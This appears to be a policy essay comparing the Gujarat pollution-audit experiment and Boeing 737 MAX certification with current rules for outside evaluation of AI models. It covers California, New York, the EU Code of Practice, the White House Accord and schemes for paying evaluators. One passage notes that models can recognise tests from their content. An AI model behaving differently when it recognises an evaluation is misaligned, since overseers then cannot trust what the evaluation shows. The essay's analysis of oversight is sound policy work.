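The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, the researchers and the pollution board made four changes:

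- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

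Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that still had the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported 93% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges' re-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 85% of readings as compliant when only about 56% were, so 29% of all readings were false passes. The four changes cut that share by about 80%.

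These numbers supply what inquiries into failures cannot, an estimate of the false clearance rate. Under the usual arrangement, auditors passed about two thirds of the readings that were over the limit. Under the new one, they passed about one in seven. If 56% of readings are within the limit to begin with, a pass from an auditor on the usual terms raises the chance of compliance to 66%, and a pass from one on the new terms raises it to about 90%. (Both figures assume that auditors never failed a clean reading.)

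Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading when the central fund was paying. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the new terms attracted more honest firms. Most of these auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had an incentive to.

Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the pollution board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in honesty, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When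 Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

They introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, but it does offer some hints. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, although nobody had randomised that timing. Firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants on the usual terms, perhaps because they thought the colleges might re-check readings there too. The changes probably depended on each other. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks without random assignment would leave a reputation for leniency as the best way to win customers.

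### What carries over to AI evaluation

The finding that transfers best to AI evaluation is that selection and payment can change an audit firm's reports even when its skills and staff stay the same. An AI evaluator's expertise or good record on other work is therefore only partly reassuring when the developer it reports on can decline to invite it back. Some evaluators, such as METR, refuse payment from AI companies, which removes one source of pressure. But a developer can still turn an evaluator away, which plants in the experiment could not do with their assigned auditors.

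The re-checks are much harder to copy for AI releases. A college could put a probe in the same chimney and find out whether the first reading was accurate, allowing for some variation between days. No comparable measurement exists for whether a model is safe to release. If two evaluators both fail to get dangerous help from a model, their elicitation may have been equally weak.

Another team can re-check some parts of an evaluation by rerunning the same tests on the same version, reading a random sample of transcripts, planting known faults, or comparing a developer's forecast of misbehaviour with the real rate. Paying for accuracy would be feasible for claims that can be checked this way, but a bad idea for broader ones. An evaluator paid for each fault it finds would have a reason to report trivial faults, and one paid for agreeing with a second evaluator would have a reason to use the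 same tests.

There is no sign that AI evaluators make up numbers the way Gujarat's auditors did. Pressure on an evaluator is more likely to affect which questions it agrees to answer, how long it keeps looking for problems, and how it words an awkward finding, and repeating the measurements would not reveal any of these effects.

Random assignment worked because dozens of audit firms (42 in the first year and 34 in the second) could do roughly the same job. By contrast, only a handful of organisations can test whether a model gives dangerous help with virology, so choosing among them at random would not change much.

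Plants also knew when their auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, which unannounced visits prevented. Unannounced tests don't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model recognises a test from its content.

Finally, honest reports reduced pollution because somebody acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off power or water to about one plant in ten. An honest evaluation of an AI model will change a developer's behaviour only if a regulator, a board or customers are prepared to respond to it.

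### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aircraft certification, the checker depends much more on the company being checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. They work for the regulator in law, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. A serious defence of the practice is that the FAA lacks the staff and, in many specialities, the expertise to do the work itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees.

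By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far, still relying on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

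The FAA group that decided what pilots must learn did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. It agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator time.

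The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, identified other information that had not reached the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

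The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. But another panel, appointed by the US transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective.

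The disagreement is partly about whether the FAA would have done better by reviewing MCAS itself instead of delegating the work. The FAA might well have approved MCAS too, given Boeing's incomplete description of it. But the FAA's own engineers would have had less reason to avoid awkward questions, and nobody at Boeing could have affected their pay. Delegation and concealment made each other worse, so it is probably a mistake to blame only one.

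Under rules Congress changed in December 2020, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA also can't delegate decisions about novel safety-critical features until it has examined the underlying assumptions itself.

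It did not change who pays them. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had requested reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs. For several years the FAA also issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternating weeks. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's re-checks because the regulator can compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors on the same production line.

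### What liability adds

A signatory may also be honest because a false statement would be expensive. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the request of prosecutors, who had reached a further agreement with Boeing.

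When a large organisation deceives others, the company typically pays, mostly at its shareholders' expense, while the relevant knowledge is spread over so many people that a court cannot attribute the deception to any of them.

British banking rules deal with this problem by naming a senior manager responsible for each important area in advance. This allowed the Prudential Regulation Authority to fine TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine was a small fraction of TSB's own, but he had to pay it himself, and other executives could read exactly what he should have done.

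The regulator punished Abarca for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, not for telling the board something he knew to be false. More careful wording in his attestation would have been a weak defence, since he would still have failed to check whether the supplier had examined its own suppliers' claims.

The easiest way to obey a rule that punishes only false statements is to say less. Suppose an executive writes that a system is ready, and a lawyer changes this to "we are not aware of any reason why the system would not be ready". The new sentence is much less likely to be false, but it is also true of almost every unready system whose faults nobody has found, so signing it provides very little evidence that the system is ready.

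The risk sections of company share filings, for example, often list nearly everything that could go wrong. This protects the company from the charge that it hid something, but investors learn little about which risks are likely.

If the law punishes only people who knew their statement was false, it can discourage testing, because a manager who has never run the test on both data centres cannot have known that it would fail. A rule based on what a reasonable person would have checked removes this advantage of not testing, but courts must then decide what was reasonable in a field where practice changes every few months.

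Liability does more good when the signatory cannot choose the wording. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its accounts in wording fixed by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and they can go to prison for a knowingly false certificate. Because they can't soften the wording, they can make signing safer only by checking more. An AI law could likewise fix a short list of statements for every release, such as which version the evaluators tested and which planned tests were not run.

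The size of a penalty matters less than the chance of getting caught. Gujarat's auditors risked losing their licences for false reports, but 29% of their readings were false because the board rarely checked them. With 20% of readings re-checked, an auditor who falsified ten at random would have had an 89% chance of having at least one re-measured.

Developers that dislike a finding can sue evaluators, and so can people harmed by a model the evaluators cleared. Evaluators with no legal protection are likely to test less and hedge their findings more. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which legally protect auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. They want these drawn narrowly enough that auditors remain responsible for careless work. An evaluator with complete protection would have little to lose by approving every model.

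### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

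The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported a clean result from a sound test would be exempt even if the model later proved dangerous. A developer that skipped the obvious tests would have more trouble showing that its confidence was reasonable, so the exemption at least does not reward developers for avoiding tests.

A large developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a model and disclose to what extent it used outside evaluators, but no developer is required to use them. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

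The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Such a fine could hardly outweigh the profit from launching a month earlier, so any deterrence must come mainly from the lawsuit, which would bring internal documents into court and embarrass the company in front of customers.

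New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also prohibits false statements and leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Quick incident reports could make false attestations easier to catch, because officials can compare them with the developer's pre-release claims.

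For a company that sells shares to the public, securities law may be a stronger threat than either state's AI law. Investors who lose money because of a material misstatement in the filing for a US share offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors who signed the filing can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Anthropic announced in such a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so that statement carries more legal risk than most system cards do.

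### When the EU Code requires outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but leaves room for internal testing, so NPR was roughly right to say that the Act only recommends outside evaluation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a detailed way of complying with the Act, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

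Companies that sign must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a team that tests only biology doesn't cover them all. There are two exceptions to the requirement for external evaluation.

The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through it. The new model must not score more than trivially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This could cover a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but would not normally cover a new flagship that beats its predecessor at hacking or biology.

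The other exception is for a developer that searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because few evaluators exist, this exception may matter more than its drafters intended. In both cases the developer must justify itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

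The Code also gives evaluators grounds to ask for adequate time and access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. SecureBio had less time than that with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The shorter time alone doesn't show a breach, because the 20-day period is an example and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to comply with the Code.

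The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the text on outside evaluation does not specify who pays. It does require an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A strict reading could exclude a small firm that earns half its income from one AI company, while a loose reading might allow any firm with a few other customers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and management independence. The AI Office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July and may still change it.

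Developers must give the AI Office their full risk report by the time the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires, while the public may get only a summary. The Office can let a company acting in good faith submit the full version up to 15 business days late. The report includes the evaluators' own reports where confidentiality agreements allow. Under these rules, a regulator could have read the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's published assessment, if METR had been working as an evaluator under the Code and its contract had allowed disclosure.

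Developers must also submit at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. This is the closest equivalent in current AI rules to Gujarat's re-checks. Officials could spot a test that the model had obviously misunderstood, or a harmful answer that a grader had missed. But five examples would seldom reveal a rare failure. If a grader had wrongly passed 5% of the answers, a sample of five would include at least one of those mistakes only 23% of the time.

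The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

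### The White House Accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made similar promises in the United States without legal backing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the signing of the voluntary agreement at the end of September. The agreement has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

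In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

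A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. This could be useful if the auditor helps to expose gaps in the standards, but an auditor that helps to write them will later be judging its own work. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline.

The auditor's task is not entirely clear. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors "to monitor model safety". Under the Accord, as the National Law Review describes it, the outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm that every control worked as designed without establishing whether the design was good enough to prevent a disaster.

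The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The National Law Review adds that the Accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence, does not require their reports to be published and carries no penalties. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the missing definition of independence a critical gap. She argues that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and that one of them could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the National Law Review describes the gap the same way.

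Auditors under the Accord are selected and paid much as they were in Gujarat before the experiment, except that Gujarat's auditors had to be certified and could lose their licences. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI companies have more to lose from a public failure than a small textile plant did, and their boards will see the reports. But an auditor who wants the contract renewed has the same reason to please the client.

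| Rule | Who chooses the outside checker | Who pays | Who sees the result | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | The developer, subject to tests of qualification and independence | Not specified, but the checker must not depend on the developer | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
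| White House Accord | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | The board committee | Nothing under the Accord itself |

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's December 2026 survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three main proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The first two would do more than the FRONTIER Act to take the choice of evaluator, or the final release decision, away from the developer.

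### Other ways to pay the checker

A developer can pay for an evaluation without paying the evaluator directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading companies contribute to a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. They estimate this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit.

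This plan follows the Gujarat experiment's random assignment and central payment fairly closely, except that a committee, rather than a lottery, would assign the assessors. It would also rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it. In AI, there may also be no other assessors to rotate in, and a new team would need weeks to learn what the old one knew about the company's systems.

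If the companies control a fund's board, assessors may worry about pleasing the industry as a whole, which could make them reluctant to conclude that a whole type of model is unsafe. Koivula and Tlaie want civil society to have a say in how the fund works, partly for this reason.

The government could also pay. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies run a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, and developers that take part may give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts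 restrict their work for others. These centres rely on the government's money instead of AI companies', but a government that wants its country's companies to win may not welcome a finding that delays them.

Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate inspections, since they pay when an inspection misses something. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An insurer that charged less for well-tested models would reward honest testing without any regulator. This could work for ordinary losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. It is much less promising for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer can't lose more than it has. Brundage and colleagues add that governments first need to rule on insurers' requests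 to exclude AI risks from their policies.

They also recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between audit firms and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. This overseer would come closest to Gujarat's re-checks, provided that it repeated some of the auditors' work. If it only read their paperwork, it would probably have approved most of the false pollution readings, which looked normal.
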